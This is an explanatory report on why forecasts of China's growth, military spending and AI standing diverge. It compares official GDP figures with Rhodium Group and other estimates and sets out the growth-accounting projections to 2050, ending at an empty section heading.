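# Why experts disagree about China's economic, military and technological future, and what this means for planning around AI

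## What is being forecast, and how far apart the experts are

China's economy is the world's second largest at market exchange rates and the largest after adjusting for price differences between countries. China is also the main military rival of the United States and home to the strongest AI developers outside America. Governments, banks, armed forces and AI companies make plans that depend on China's future. The experts they consult disagree widely, often even about where China stands today.

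China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) put economic growth in 2025 at 5.0 percent after inflation. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy*, a year-end review by a New York research firm, put it at 2.5 to 3 percent. For the decades to 2050, Brookings' *Peak China*, a 2023 commentary from a Washington think tank, cites a range of 2 to 5 percent a year from Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng of the Lowy Institute in Sydney.

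*What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a tracker from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares China's official military budget with outside estimates, including one from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute whose figures many researchers use. The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, has published a figure more than twice SIPRI's. On AI, CAISI, a US government testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about 8 months behind the best American models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its new Kimi K3 matched the best American models, as Chris McGuire recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

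| Quantity | Figures, from low to high |
|---|---|
| Real growth in 2025 | Rhodium Group: 2.5 to 3%. China's National Bureau of Statistics: 5% |
| Average yearly growth to 2050 | Rajah and Leng: 2 to 5% |
| Military spending | Official budget for 2025: about $247 billion. SIPRI for 2025: $335.5 billion. American Enterprise Institute for 2022: over $700 billion |
| Distance behind the US in AI | Moonshot: roughly none. CAISI: about 8 months |

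The growth rate to 2050 is the only forecast in the table. The rest concerns goods and services that China has already produced, money it has already spent, and models that anyone can download. A good part of the apparent disagreement about China's future is therefore about its present. The sums are also large. Rhodium Group estimates that the difference between 2 and 5 percent growth amounts to half a trillion dollars of demand.

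### How big China is, and who does the counting

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a given period. China's was 140.19 trillion yuan in 2025, which China's State Council (2026) converts to about $20 trillion at the market exchange rate, the rate at which currencies trade. That rate has been about 7 yuan to the dollar in recent years. World output at market rates was $118.2 trillion according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so China produced about 17 percent of it.

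But a yuan buys more in China than its dollar price suggests, because rent, haircuts and labour cost less there. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a conversion rate that corrects for this by making the same goods cost the same in both countries. If a basket of goods costs $100 in the United States and 340 yuan in China, the PPP rate is 3.4 yuan to the dollar, whatever currency traders are doing. (The IMF's figures imply a rate close to that one.)

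At PPP, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6 percent of world output and the United States 14.6 percent. World output at PPP was $210.3 trillion, so these shares are worth about $41 trillion and $31 trillion. The American figure is the same at market rates, because a PPP dollar is defined by what a dollar buys in the United States. China's economy is about a third larger than America's at PPP, although America's is about one and a half times the size of China's at market rates.

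Which rate to use depends on the question. Market rates suit questions about what China can buy from abroad, such as oil or foreign chips, and CSIS's *Unpacking China's GDP* recommends them for comparing global economic power. PPP is better for questions about what China can do with its own builders, soldiers and engineers.

The National Bureau of Statistics compiles China's official growth figures. The IMF (2026) also reports 5 percent for 2025, but its database takes China's national accounts from the bureau, so this is not an independent estimate.

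The bureau's growth figures are compared with a target that China's leaders announce each March at the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of the legislature and its advisory body. Five-year plans, the fourteenth of which ended in 2025, set the longer direction. Officials care a great deal about hitting the target, and foreign forecasters watch it too. According to Carnegie China's *How to Predict China’s Economic Performance for 2025* (2025), most banks began 2025 expecting growth well below the 5 percent target, but changed their minds in late March after the leadership's ambitious pronouncements at the Two Sessions.

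Someone forecasting Chinese growth may be predicting what the economy will do or what the statistics bureau will announce. In December 2025, Rhodium Group put actual growth at 3 percent or less and wrote that Beijing would almost certainly claim 5 percent or more, which it did.

The size of China's economy is only part of why the United States treats it as its main rival. China is also the only country that comes close to the United States in economic weight, military power and AI all at once. Russia, the other obvious candidate, has an economy about an eighth the size of China's. China's military spending rose from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation, according to CSIS, and China now spends more than the next 22 countries of the Indo-Pacific combined. In 2025 China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), set a record for air and sea activity around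 Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms.

### Estimates, projections and forecasts

Newspapers use these words almost interchangeably, which hides a lot.

An estimate is a judgement of a past or present quantity that nobody can observe directly. GDP is such a quantity, because statisticians have to assemble it from surveys and records. Rhodium Group's figure of 2.5 to 3 percent for China's GDP growth in 2025 is therefore an estimate, and so is the official figure of 5 percent, which the statistics bureau itself labels a preliminary estimate.

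A projection is an estimate of what will happen if certain assumptions hold. In February 2026 the IMF projected 4.5 percent growth for China in 2026. For its April figures for the world economy, the IMF assumed that oil would average $82.22 a barrel in 2026, that exchange rates among advanced economies would stay steady, and that governments would stick to their established policies. If oil turns out to cost more, the projection hasn't exactly failed, but it no longer applies. Something like this happened in October, when the IMF, which had raised its figure for China since February, lowered it back to 4.5 percent. The New Indian Express' *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026) attributes the cut to higher energy prices from the conflict in the Middle East.

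A projection becomes a forecast when someone says how likely its assumptions are. Rhodium Group's figure of 1 to 2.5 percent growth in 2026, reported in The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025*, is a forecast in this sense. It rests on the assumption that Beijing will not carry out the reforms that would lift household spending. Rhodium Group's analysts see no concrete sign of such reforms and advise readers to leave them out of their calculations. Rajah and Leng's study contains both a projection and a forecast. It projects growth of 5 percent a year to 2050 under generous assumptions about investment and productivity, but Rajah and Leng think growth of 2 to 3 percent is most likely.

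The distinction matters for judging the forecasts because the two sides have no measure of Chinese growth that they both accept. China's economy grew 4.6 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. That figure favors the IMF's forecast over Rhodium Group's only if the official data are reliable, which Rhodium Group disputes.

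### Five sources of disagreement

Experts can look at the same country and come away with different numbers for five broad reasons.

- Data quality: whether the raw numbers are right. Rhodium Group points out that China's monthly series for spending on buildings, infrastructure and equipment fell 8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the official GDP accounts had investment still adding 0.9 percentage points to growth.
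- Scope: what gets counted. The official defence budget leaves out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force whose central budget alone was $25.1 billion in 2025, according to CSIS.
- Conversion: how to put figures into common units. M. Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham, whose work CSIS cites, used PPP rates for each kind of military spending and got $471 billion for 2024, about 1.4 times the figure at market exchange rates.
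- Model: how change happens. Rajah and Leng add up labour, capital and productivity and get a marked slowdown, while the economic commentator Martin Wolf, whom Brookings cites, sees ample room for catching up because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not slow dramatically on passing China's present income level.
- Future choices: what leaders will decide. In Brookings' account, growth lands near the bottom of the range to 2050 if the Communist Party keeps its tight hold on business, and could reach at least the middle if private firms get more freedom.

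These causes of disagreement have different remedies, so it helps to know which one is behind a given dispute. Access to the statistics bureau's raw surveys would help with a dispute about data quality, but not with one about scope or conversion, where both sides may have every fact right and be answering different questions. Researchers can address a dispute about models by testing the models against history. Research can't resolve a dispute about future choices, at least until somebody makes those choices.

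Estimates of the AI gap between the US and China differ in scope and in unit. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 2 months behind on the tests its maker chose to report and about 8 months behind on the wider set that CAISI ran, a difference that mostly reflects which tests were included. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of around 3 percent instead of a lag in months. There is no fixed way to convert percentage points into months, so a small percentage gap does not necessarily mean a short lag.

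### Why a fast-changing rival is harder to forecast

China is harder to forecast than a stable, open country. In a stable, open country, a forecaster can do reasonably well by assuming that next year will look much like last year, and can check that assumption against decades of comparable data that people have little reason to hide. The assumption is less reliable for China, where there is also less comparable data and more reason to hide it.

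China's data series are short. Market reforms began only in the late 1970s, and much of the data since then comes from conditions that no longer hold. Brookings notes that the working-age population grew 1.7 percent a year between 1980 and 2010 and will shrink by 0.9 percent a year from now to 2050. China has never had a modern economy with a workforce that shrank for decades, so forecasters have to rely on other countries' experience or on theory. Military data are even more limited. The UN has a breakdown of Chinese military spending by category for only eight years, the earliest being 2006.

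China's record also contains structural breaks, points at which old relationships between the numbers stop holding. Property was a major source of Chinese growth for years, and some estimates put the sector as high as 29 percent of GDP. By late 2025, according to Rhodium Group, builders were starting fewer than a quarter as many projects as at the peak in early 2021. A model fitted to data from the boom years would have had no basis for predicting that drop. Between April 2023 and April 2025 the IMF cut its projection for the size of China's economy at the end of the decade by well over a trillion dollars, which CSIS attributes largely to the property slump and a slow recovery from the pandemic. Rajah and Leng exclude large technological and geopolitical surprises from their own range, which is reasonable for economists but leaves out the case that matters most to anyone planning around AI.

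The Chinese government is also secretive about its military. It releases no detailed prices for military goods, so outsiders comparing a Chinese destroyer with an American one have to guess what the Chinese ship cost. Its most recent defence white paper dates from July 2019.

The last difficulty is that Chinese officials react to economic forecasts and try to shape them. According to Rhodium Group, party outlets called for stronger "management of economic expectations" during 2025. A gloomy forecast can also prove wrong because it frightens the leadership into changing course. Brookings suggests that poor growth might make a return to pragmatism more likely.

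Military rivals react to their estimates of each other in the same way. China began its military modernisation in earnest after a crisis over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 showed how little the PLA could do to keep foreign forces away. The build-up has since helped push up American and allied military budgets, and Taiwan has promised to spend 5 percent of its GDP on defence by 2030. In AI, Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on American policy, which Washington bases partly on its own estimate of the gap.

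### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts divide what they don't know into secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody knows, such as what the Chinese navy pays for a destroyer or how many chips Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. A spy, a leak or a new disclosure rule could reveal it at any time. A mystery is something that nobody knows, even in Beijing, because it isn't settled yet, such as whether China's leaders in 2040 will give private business more freedom.

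Collecting more information helps uncover secrets. With mysteries, it mostly adds detail and can make a planner more confident without making them better informed. It helps more to set out how a mystery could turn out and watch for early signs of each outcome. Growth to 2050 is nearly all mystery, while China's military spending last year is largely a secret, once analysts have agreed on what to count.

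Growth in 2025 fits neither category well. The year is over, but nobody may know how much the economy grew. Even a spy with full access to the statistics bureau might find only the same doubtful figure of 5 percent. Rhodium Group reports that in December 2025 the front page of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, carried a call from Xi Jinping for local officials to stop inflating growth to win promotion. The Standard adds that if Rhodium's lower estimate is right, Beijing itself could struggle to judge how urgently it needs to act.

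## Whether China's official growth figures can be trusted

China's official growth figure for 2025 is 5 percent, while Rhodium Group estimates 2.5 to 3 percent. Economists have two main ways of checking a figure like this. They can rebuild GDP from its parts, as Rhodium does, or they can look at indicators that usually rise and fall with the economy, such as factory output, rail freight or how brightly cities shine at night. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four Federal Reserve Board economists, used such indicators and found no sign that official growth figures had been too high since 2020.

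### Rebuilding growth from its parts

GDP is the sum of household consumption, government consumption, investment, and net exports (exports minus imports). Each part's contribution to GDP growth is its growth rate times its share of GDP. Household consumption is roughly two-fifths of China's GDP, so when it grows 5 percent, it adds about 2 percentage points to GDP growth.

Rhodium Group lists its own contributions for 2025 beside the official ones, which ran only to September when it published the comparison in December.

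| Contribution to growth in 2025, in percentage points | Official | Rhodium Group |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Government consumption | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Investment (capital formation) | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Total growth | 5.2% | 2.5 to 3.0% |

The statistics bureau publishes only a combined figure for consumption, 2.8 points, so the split between households and government in the official column is Rhodium Group's estimate. At the midpoints of Rhodium's ranges, the two totals differ by about 2.5 points, of which investment accounts for about 1.9.

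Capital formation, the investment part of GDP, is also around two-fifths of the total, so the official figure implies that investment grew a little over 2 percent in real terms, while Rhodium Group's figure implies that it shrank by 2 or 3 percent. Property is one reason to think it shrank. In August 2020 the government limited how much indebted developers could borrow. By the end of 2024, Barcelona and colleagues report, residential construction had fallen more than 40 percent and property sales more than 70 percent. In 2025 the weakness spread beyond property. Rhodium Group notes that growth in manufacturing investment dropped from 9.2 percent in 2024 to 1.9 percent in the first eleven months of 2025, and that yuan lending grew by only 6.3 percent, a record low. Fixed-asset investment, the monthly series for spending on buildings, infrastructure and equipment, was 11 percent lower between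 July and November than in the same months a year earlier.

The official figures and Rhodium Group's estimate differ only slightly on household spending. The bureau's survey shows real spending per person rising 4.7 percent, which adds about 2 percentage points to GDP growth. Rhodium lowers that contribution to 1.7 points to match retail sales after inflation. Retail sales growth fell from 6.4 percent in May to 1.3 percent in November as government subsidies for trading in old cars and appliances ran down.

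Government consumption is about a sixth of GDP, so it would have to grow almost 5 percent to add 0.8 percentage points to GDP growth. According to finance ministry data, general budget spending rose only 1.4 percent through November. Local governments, many of them dealing with debt, raised theirs by 0.6 percent. Rhodium Group bases its estimate of a 0.3-point contribution on these figures.

Rhodium Group's estimate for net exports is higher than the bureau's. Export volumes rose 10 percent while the value of imports barely changed. Rhodium Group is more credible because it adjusts the official numbers upward when the evidence supports doing so.

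Three-quarters of the gap comes from investment, where the evidence is poorest. Rhodium Group itself writes that the fixed-asset series is falling so fast that its reliability is in question. It also thinks the series overstated investment in earlier years by missing much of the property collapse. The current figures may be too low, or they may only be catching up with a fall that happened years ago.

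The series is also in current prices, so falling investment prices make the decline look larger than it was in real terms. BOFIT's *China’s economic growth slowed as the year progressed; 2026 policy priorities unveiled* (2025), a weekly review from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, put the fall in those prices at 2 to 3 percent in the year to June. Yicai Global's *Is the Chinese Economy Running Out of Gas?* (2025) estimates that fixed-asset investment grew 1.8 percent in real terms over the first three quarters of 2025, although the headline figure was slightly negative. The last quarter was much worse, bringing the full-year fall to 3.8 percent, according to BOFIT's *In China, official 2025 GDP figure aligns with target* (2026). If prices fell 2 to 3 percent over the whole year, the real fall was about 1 to 2 percent, which is still far from the official increase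 but milder than most of Rhodium Group's range.

### Reading growth off other indicators

Barcelona and colleagues started with a large set of indicators, including industrial production, retail sales, property data and other countries' reported exports to China. They fed these into a dynamic factor model, a statistical technique that estimates the movement many series share. If factory output, retail sales and exports to China all dip in the same quarter, the common factor dips too, but a blip in one series hardly affects it. The economists then converted this factor into a GDP growth rate.

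For the 2010s, their index casts doubt on the official figures. It shows growth falling by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then rebounding by about as much, while official growth declined slowly and almost steadily. The two measures have been close since early 2020, and both showed China growing at around 5 percent in late 2024. Official growth has also become less suspiciously smooth. Its volatility was among the lowest of 109 economies before the pandemic and has been near the middle since.

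They also explain how the economy could grow this fast during a property bust. Net exports contributed more to growth in 2020 to 2024 than in any other five-year period since the 2008 financial crisis. Manufacturing investment rose by over 2 percent of GDP, which offset a decline in real estate investment.

The result is weaker than it looks because the model takes the long-run growth trend from official GDP and uses the indicators only to estimate the cycle around it. If the bureau added 2 points to growth every year, the trend and the index would both be 2 points too high, and the index would still match the official figures. An exaggeration that began suddenly should show up at first, until the trend caught up with it. Rhodium Group alleges something in between, a gap of 2 to 4 points that opened in 2022 and has lasted four years. The model might have detected part of that gap, but it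 can't reliably rule it out.

Many of the indicators also come from the same statistics bureau. The data end in December 2024, before fixed-asset investment began to fall, so the model can't show whether the official growth figures for 2025 are accurate.

A similar index covers later years. The San Francisco Fed's *How Severe Is China's Slowdown?* (2019) introduced the China Cyclical Activity Tracker, which combines eight indicators. Its designers compared over 16,000 possible combinations by how closely each followed exports to China as recorded by its trading partners, figures that Chinese officials cannot alter. In 2019 the tracker showed that official growth had been too smooth since 2013 but was accurate by mid-2019. But Econbrowser's *Catching up with the news overseas, China downside surprise* (July 2026), a post on an economics blog, noted that the tracker showed slower growth than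 the official data through the end of 2025.

Only some of this apparent support for Rhodium Group is independent. Fixed-asset investment and new floor space are two of the tracker's eight components, so the disputed series also pulls the tracker down.

### Shopping, taxes and night lights

The older studies disagree less than they seem to, because they test for different faults. Official figures could understate how much growth fluctuates, overstate average growth, or misstate the size of the economy.

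In a 2016 article, Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu used Engel curves to test whether China's official figures were too smooth. An Engel curve shows how the share of income people spend on something changes as they get richer. As Chinese families get richer, they spend a smaller share on grain and a larger share on eating out, so economists can use changes in spending to estimate how fast living standards are rising without the official price index. They found that consumption grew faster than reported in the 1990s and slower than reported in the 2000s, so the official statistics were smoother than actual growth. Errors like these can be large in a single year even if they cancel out over two decades.

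Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel (2013), in *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures*, used trading partners' records to measure how Chinese GDP had moved with trade from 2000 to 2009, then predicted GDP for the next three years from trade alone. Their predictions roughly matched the official slowdown of 2012, but they acknowledged that their method would miss steady over-reporting, for much the same reason as the Federal Reserve Board's model would.

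The strongest evidence that official figures overstate average growth comes from *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Local governments collect the data behind the national accounts, and they have a reason to exaggerate because Beijing rewards them for meeting growth and investment targets. The national statistics bureau knows this and adjusts their figures. The paper tests whether it adjusts enough, using value-added tax records and local indicators that are harder to manipulate. Firms pay this tax on the value they add to the goods they sell, so they have little reason to report activity that never happened. According to Quartz's *Here is what’s better than GDP to measure China’s economic growth*, the paper found that official figures overstated growth by 1.7 percentage points a year from 2008 to 2016, enough to make the economy more than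 10 percent smaller than reported. The San Francisco Fed cites 1.8 points for 2010 to 2016.

Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2017 post for the New York Fed, estimating that growth after 2012 was never much below the official rate and in many years was above it. They based their estimate on electricity, rail freight and bank loans. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, said in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by these three indicators because the GDP figures were "man-made". Analysts had been giving the three equal weight. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin instead set the weights by how well each indicator predicted how fast provinces brightened at night, as measured by satellite. This method assumes that errors in the satellite data (from clouds, say) are unrelated to errors in the statistics. It gave bank loans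 six to eight times the weight of rail freight.

The night-lights study has two weaknesses. Its index was matched to official GDP before 2012, so it too can't show a bias that was already there. The more serious problem is that bank lending has since slowed. When the study was written, lending had been growing at a steady 12 or 13 percent a year. By late 2025 it was growing at about half that rate, and *China Bulletin July 23, 2026* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes credit growth as at record lows. Because the index gives so much weight to lending, it would probably show weak growth today. A follow-up, *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn’t Appear Overstated* (Clark, Dawson and colleagues, 2017), found that each extra yuan of credit was already producing less growth, so the old weights may no longer hold. Either way, people who cite the night-lights study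 to defend today's figures are relying on a relationship from a credit boom that has ended.

In a 2022 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Luis Martínez found that autocracies report more GDP growth than democracies for the same increase in night-time light. This suggests that autocracies exaggerate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. If China's figures were exaggerated by that much, reported growth of 5 percent would mean actual growth of about 3.7 percent. But the estimate is based on dozens of governments, and China may exaggerate more or less than that.

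CSIS's *Broken Abacus?*, which Rhodium Group produced in 2015, rebuilt China's GDP from the bottom up and found that official statistics probably understated the size of the economy. Rhodium Group is now a leading sceptic of China's official growth figures, but its earlier finding shows that it doesn't always mark China down.

### Why falling prices make growth hard to measure

Statisticians first measure GDP in current prices, which gives nominal GDP. They then remove the change in prices, using an index called a deflator, to get real growth. In the third quarter of 2025, China's statistics bureau reported real growth of 4.8 percent, while nominal GDP grew 3.7 percent. For both figures to be right, prices across the economy must have fallen by about 1 percent.

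If prices fell by less than that, real growth was lower. BOFIT's *Official figures on track to meet China’s GDP target* (2025) shows how much growth estimates depend on the measure of prices. The Finnish study accepts the bureau's nominal GDP and published price indices, but builds seven deflators of its own. Some apply the official price index for each sector, such as industry or services, to that sector's output. Others summarise many price indices as a few common movements. For that quarter, the first approach gave average growth of 3.5 percent and the second 5.7 percent. With the same nominal figure, official real growth could therefore be clearly overstated if prices were flat or clearly understated if they fell by almost 2 percent. The average of all seven estimates was only a tenth of a point below the official figure for the quarter, but about 1 point below it for the whole of 2025.

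China's car market shows why a price war makes real growth hard to measure. Yicai Global reports that the number of passenger cars sold in China rose 14 percent in the third quarter of 2025 while their total value didn't change. Real growth was 14 percent if the cars were as good as last year's, but less if buyers switched to smaller and plainer models. Statisticians have to make this judgment for thousands of products, and when prices are falling fast, their errors can be as large as the growth they are trying to measure.

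Falling prices also usually mean that demand is weak. Rhodium Group argues that no economy has ever recorded 5 percent real growth through years of deflation, and China had by then been in deflation for ten quarters in a row. This suggests that the official figures overstate growth, but doesn't prove it.

 Strong factories and weak shoppers, the combination that Barcelona and colleagues describe, would produce rising output and falling prices together.

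Prices began to rise in 2026. China's output in the first nine months was 107.11 trillion yuan, 5.7 trillion more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Nominal growth was therefore about 5.6 percent, against real growth of 4.6 percent, which implies that the deflator rose about 1 percent. This weakens the deflation argument for this year, but the measurement problem remains. Derek Scissors, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, doubts the deflator for the first half of 2026, according to Econbrowser. If prices actually rose 2 percent, real growth was closer to 3.6 percent.

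### How yearly gaps add up to 11 percent

Rhodium Group estimates that China's real GDP in 2025 was around 11 percent below the official figure. The gap in any single year's growth is much smaller, but the gaps compound. The table shows this effect, with GDP in 2021 set to 100 and growth in each later year taken from the middle of Rhodium Group's range.

| Year | Official growth | Rhodium Group's growth | Official GDP | Rhodium Group's GDP | Shortfall |
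|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.0% | about −1% | 103.0 | 99.0 | 3.9% |
| 2023 | 5.2% | 1.75% | 108.4 | 100.7 | 7.0% |
| 2024 | 5.0% | 2.6% | 113.8 | 103.4 | 9.2% |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 2.75% | 119.5 | 106.2 | 11.1% |

Rhodium Group says only that growth was negative in 2022, when China had major lockdowns. Its total shortfall against the official figures implies that the economy shrank by about 1 percent that year. More than half of the shortfall dates from 2022 and 2023, so someone who accepts Rhodium Group's figure for 2025 but not its view of 2022 should estimate a smaller shortfall.

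An 11 percent cut would still leave China's economy about a fifth larger than America's at purchasing power parity, instead of a third larger. Whether the cut applies depends on where the error is. If the bureau has the yuan totals right and only the deflator wrong, as BOFIT's method assumes, the economy's current size in dollars doesn't change. Rhodium Group puts most of the error in investment, which would mean some of the reported spending never took place.

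The Chinese government may have no more accurate growth figure than the one it publishes. Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China’s Economic Data* (2025) argues that Beijing keeps no secret set of national accounts, because compiling them is so laborious that nobody would do it twice, but that the leadership probably knows growth is weaker than reported. As evidence, it says that censors silenced Chinese economists who put growth about 3 points below the official rate, and that officials were cutting interest rates and approving subsidies as if in a crisis. The second point is open to doubt. Guo Kai of CF40, a Beijing think tank, says in Pekingnology's *China’s economy has finally turned the corner* that the government spent only 91 percent of its budget in 2025. If it had believed growth had halved, it would presumably have spent the rest.

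### Growth without investment in 2026

The argument over investment has sharpened this year. Official GDP grew 4.6 percent from January to September, yet fixed-asset investment fell 7.2 percent, as Li (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times. The National Bureau of Statistics' full release, *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026), shows that investment fell 20.6 percent in property, 4.2 percent in infrastructure and 2.1 percent in manufacturing. Excluding property, total investment still fell 4.2 percent. The overall decline has also steepened since the first half, when investment fell 5.7 percent and economists polled for Caixin Global's *China’s Investment Slide Deepens as Infrastructure Joins Property Decline* (2026) had expected a fall of 4.7 percent.

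Investment is still growing in the GDP accounts. Xinhua's *透视“十五五”开局之年中国经济三季报* (2026) attributes over 70 percent of growth in the first nine months to domestic demand, and nearly half to consumption. Capital formation, the rest of domestic demand, therefore contributed a little over a fifth of growth, or about 1 percentage point.

Fixed-asset investment came to 33.4 trillion yuan, so a 7.2 percent fall means about 2.6 trillion less than the year before, or roughly 2.5 percent of GDP. Something has to explain the gap of roughly 3.5 points between that loss and a gain of 1 point.

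The two series diverge partly because they measure different things. Trivium China's *China’s fixed asset investment*, from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, replies to the sceptics that the bureau uses capital formation, not fixed-asset investment, to calculate quarterly GDP. Capital formation leaves out land and second-hand purchases, so it doesn't drop when developers stop buying land, as fixed-asset investment does. Rhodium Group accepts these differences but doubts that they are large enough to account for the discrepancy, which it says the bureau has never explained.

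Capital formation also includes goods that firms have made but not yet sold. BOFIT's *China’s GDP growth slows in second quarter* (2026) suggests that some of the investment in the accounts is unsold stock piling up in warehouses, as often happens when demand is weak. This would reconcile the numbers without any falsification. But stocks add to growth only when they build up faster than the year before, so the explanation becomes less plausible with each year it is needed. If it is right, later growth would also suffer, since firms with full warehouses eventually cut production.

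Cheaper construction helped explain the gap in 2025, but it probably explains less of it now. Factory-gate prices rose 2.3 percent over the nine months, and if building costs also rose, fixed-asset investment fell by more than 7.2 percent in real terms.

Another possibility is that local officials padded their investment figures for years and have now stopped, perhaps because Xi Jinping told them to. Reported investment would then fall even if builders and factories were spending as much as before. Guo Kai and his colleague Zhu He thought something was wrong with the 2025 investment data because the data had diverged from other indicators. They predicted a rebound in early 2026, and in April they said it had begun. Reported investment has since fallen steeply, which weakens their case but doesn't show that the data are right.

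BOFIT found one detail that supports the bureau. In the first half of 2026, spending on construction and installation fell 8 percent while spending on equipment rose 8 percent. If China is building fewer flats and buying more machines, investment could be weak overall without having collapsed. Even so, weak investment is hard to reconcile with the accounts for the second quarter, which show it contributing 1.5 points to growth.

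### What forecasters make of it now

Rhodium Group has not softened its criticism. In January, *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth* (Tian, Wright and Feng, 2026) used the statistics bureau's own tables of trade between industries to argue that high technology is still too small to replace property and infrastructure. In February, *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (Wright, 2026) added that growth would depend far more on exports in 2026 than before. In July, Wright complained on the Straits Times podcast *Is China's economy broken?* (Garekar, 2026) that most analysts read Chinese data through the government's long-term plans, which they would not do for any other economy.

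Rhodium Group forecast that China's economy would grow 1 to 2.5 percent in 2026, with net exports adding 1 to 1.5 points and investment falling further. The export forecast has held up well, since the shares of growth reported by Xinhua leave at most 1.4 points for net exports. Rhodium's estimates and the official figures are therefore again consistent on trade but differ on the domestic economy.

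The IMF, whose 4.5 percent for 2026 rests on the official accounts, expected in July that growth would slow to 4.1 percent in 2027.

BOFIT's estimates fall between the two. Its alternative estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 3.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 4.7 that includes the official 4.3. In November BOFIT (2026) forecast actual growth of around 4 percent for the year and predicted that the official figure would again be within the target of 4.5 to 5. This is probably the easiest position to defend, because it assumes only that the price adjustment is wrong, which is likely when prices have been moving this much, and it doesn't depend on the fixed-asset series. Growth could still be well below 4 percent if the fall in investment is mostly real.

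For 2025, the official growth figure and the middle of Rhodium Group's range are 2.25 percentage points apart. BOFIT's estimate suggests that conversion into constant prices could account for about 1 point. The rest, at least 1.25 points, is a problem of data quality, because it requires the yuan totals themselves to be wrong, mainly for investment. Scope explains little of the gap, since both sides are trying to measure the same GDP, although it is the bureau's best defence of its investment figures. Rival models of growth and the future choices of China's leaders explain almost none of it, because the year is over. They matter only slightly more for 2026. The IMF and the middle of Rhodium Group's range are 2.75 points apart for that year, but about four-fifths of that gap was already in their 2025 figures.

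## How fast China can grow in the long run

Forecasts of China's economic growth to 2050 range from 2 to 5 percent a year. Forecasters mostly agree on how many workers China will have, but they disagree on how much it will invest, how well it will use the money, and whether the Communist Party will let private firms decide where the money goes.

### Splitting growth into its sources

Growth accounting splits an economy's growth into contributions from labour, capital (buildings, machines and infrastructure) and productivity:

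growth of output = labour share × growth of labour + capital share × growth of capital + growth of productivity

The shares are the portions of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital. They add up to one, and each is roughly half in China. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the labour and capital terms from total growth, so the result also includes any errors in the data.

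If labour's share of income is one half, a working-age population growing 1.7 percent a year, as China's did in the boom decades, adds about 0.85 points to yearly growth, while one shrinking 0.9 percent a year subtracts about 0.45. Ageing therefore lowers yearly growth by about 1.3 points. Growth averaged 10.5 percent between 1990 and 2010, so a shrinking workforce explains only a small part of a fall to 2 or 3 percent.

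Capital matters more. China invested 43 percent of its GDP in 2023, according to Brookings. Suppose its capital stock is worth three times its yearly GDP, and 5 percent of that stock wears out each year. Investing 43 percent of GDP then makes the stock grow about 9 percent a year. Once the stock is worth four times GDP, investing the same share makes it grow less than 6 percent, because new investment is smaller relative to the existing stock and more of it goes to replacing what wears out. If capital's share of income is one half, that slowdown lowers GDP growth by almost 2 percentage points.

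### How Rajah and Leng get to 2 to 3 percent

Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng start from growth of 6 percent, China's average before the pandemic, and work out how each of the three sources of growth will change. Labour is easy to project because most of the workers of 2045 are already alive. Investment is harder. China has already built the obviously worthwhile roads, railways and flats, so each new project tends to add less to output than the last. Horváth reports in *Peak China on the Horizon?* that growth in their central projection slows to 3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2040.

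Their high and low cases differ mainly in how much China invests in future, in which sectors, and how productive that investment is. Building a flat that stays empty adds to GDP that year but very little afterwards, while a good machine tool adds to output for years. The table shows roughly what each outcome requires. The capital and productivity figures are round numbers for illustration, not Rajah and Leng's own.

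| Contribution to yearly growth, in points | Growth of 2.5% | Growth of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, shrinking 0.9% a year | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Capital, growing 4% or 6% a year | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Productivity | 0.95 | 2.45 |

To grow 5 percent a year, China would need to keep building up capital quickly and get much better at using it. That is difficult but possible, so Rajah and Leng don't rule it out.

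Their central projection was pessimistic when it came out in 2022. Horváth notes that most of the twenty recent studies they looked at expected growth to average 3.5 to 4 percent between 2020 and 2050.

### Regression to the mean

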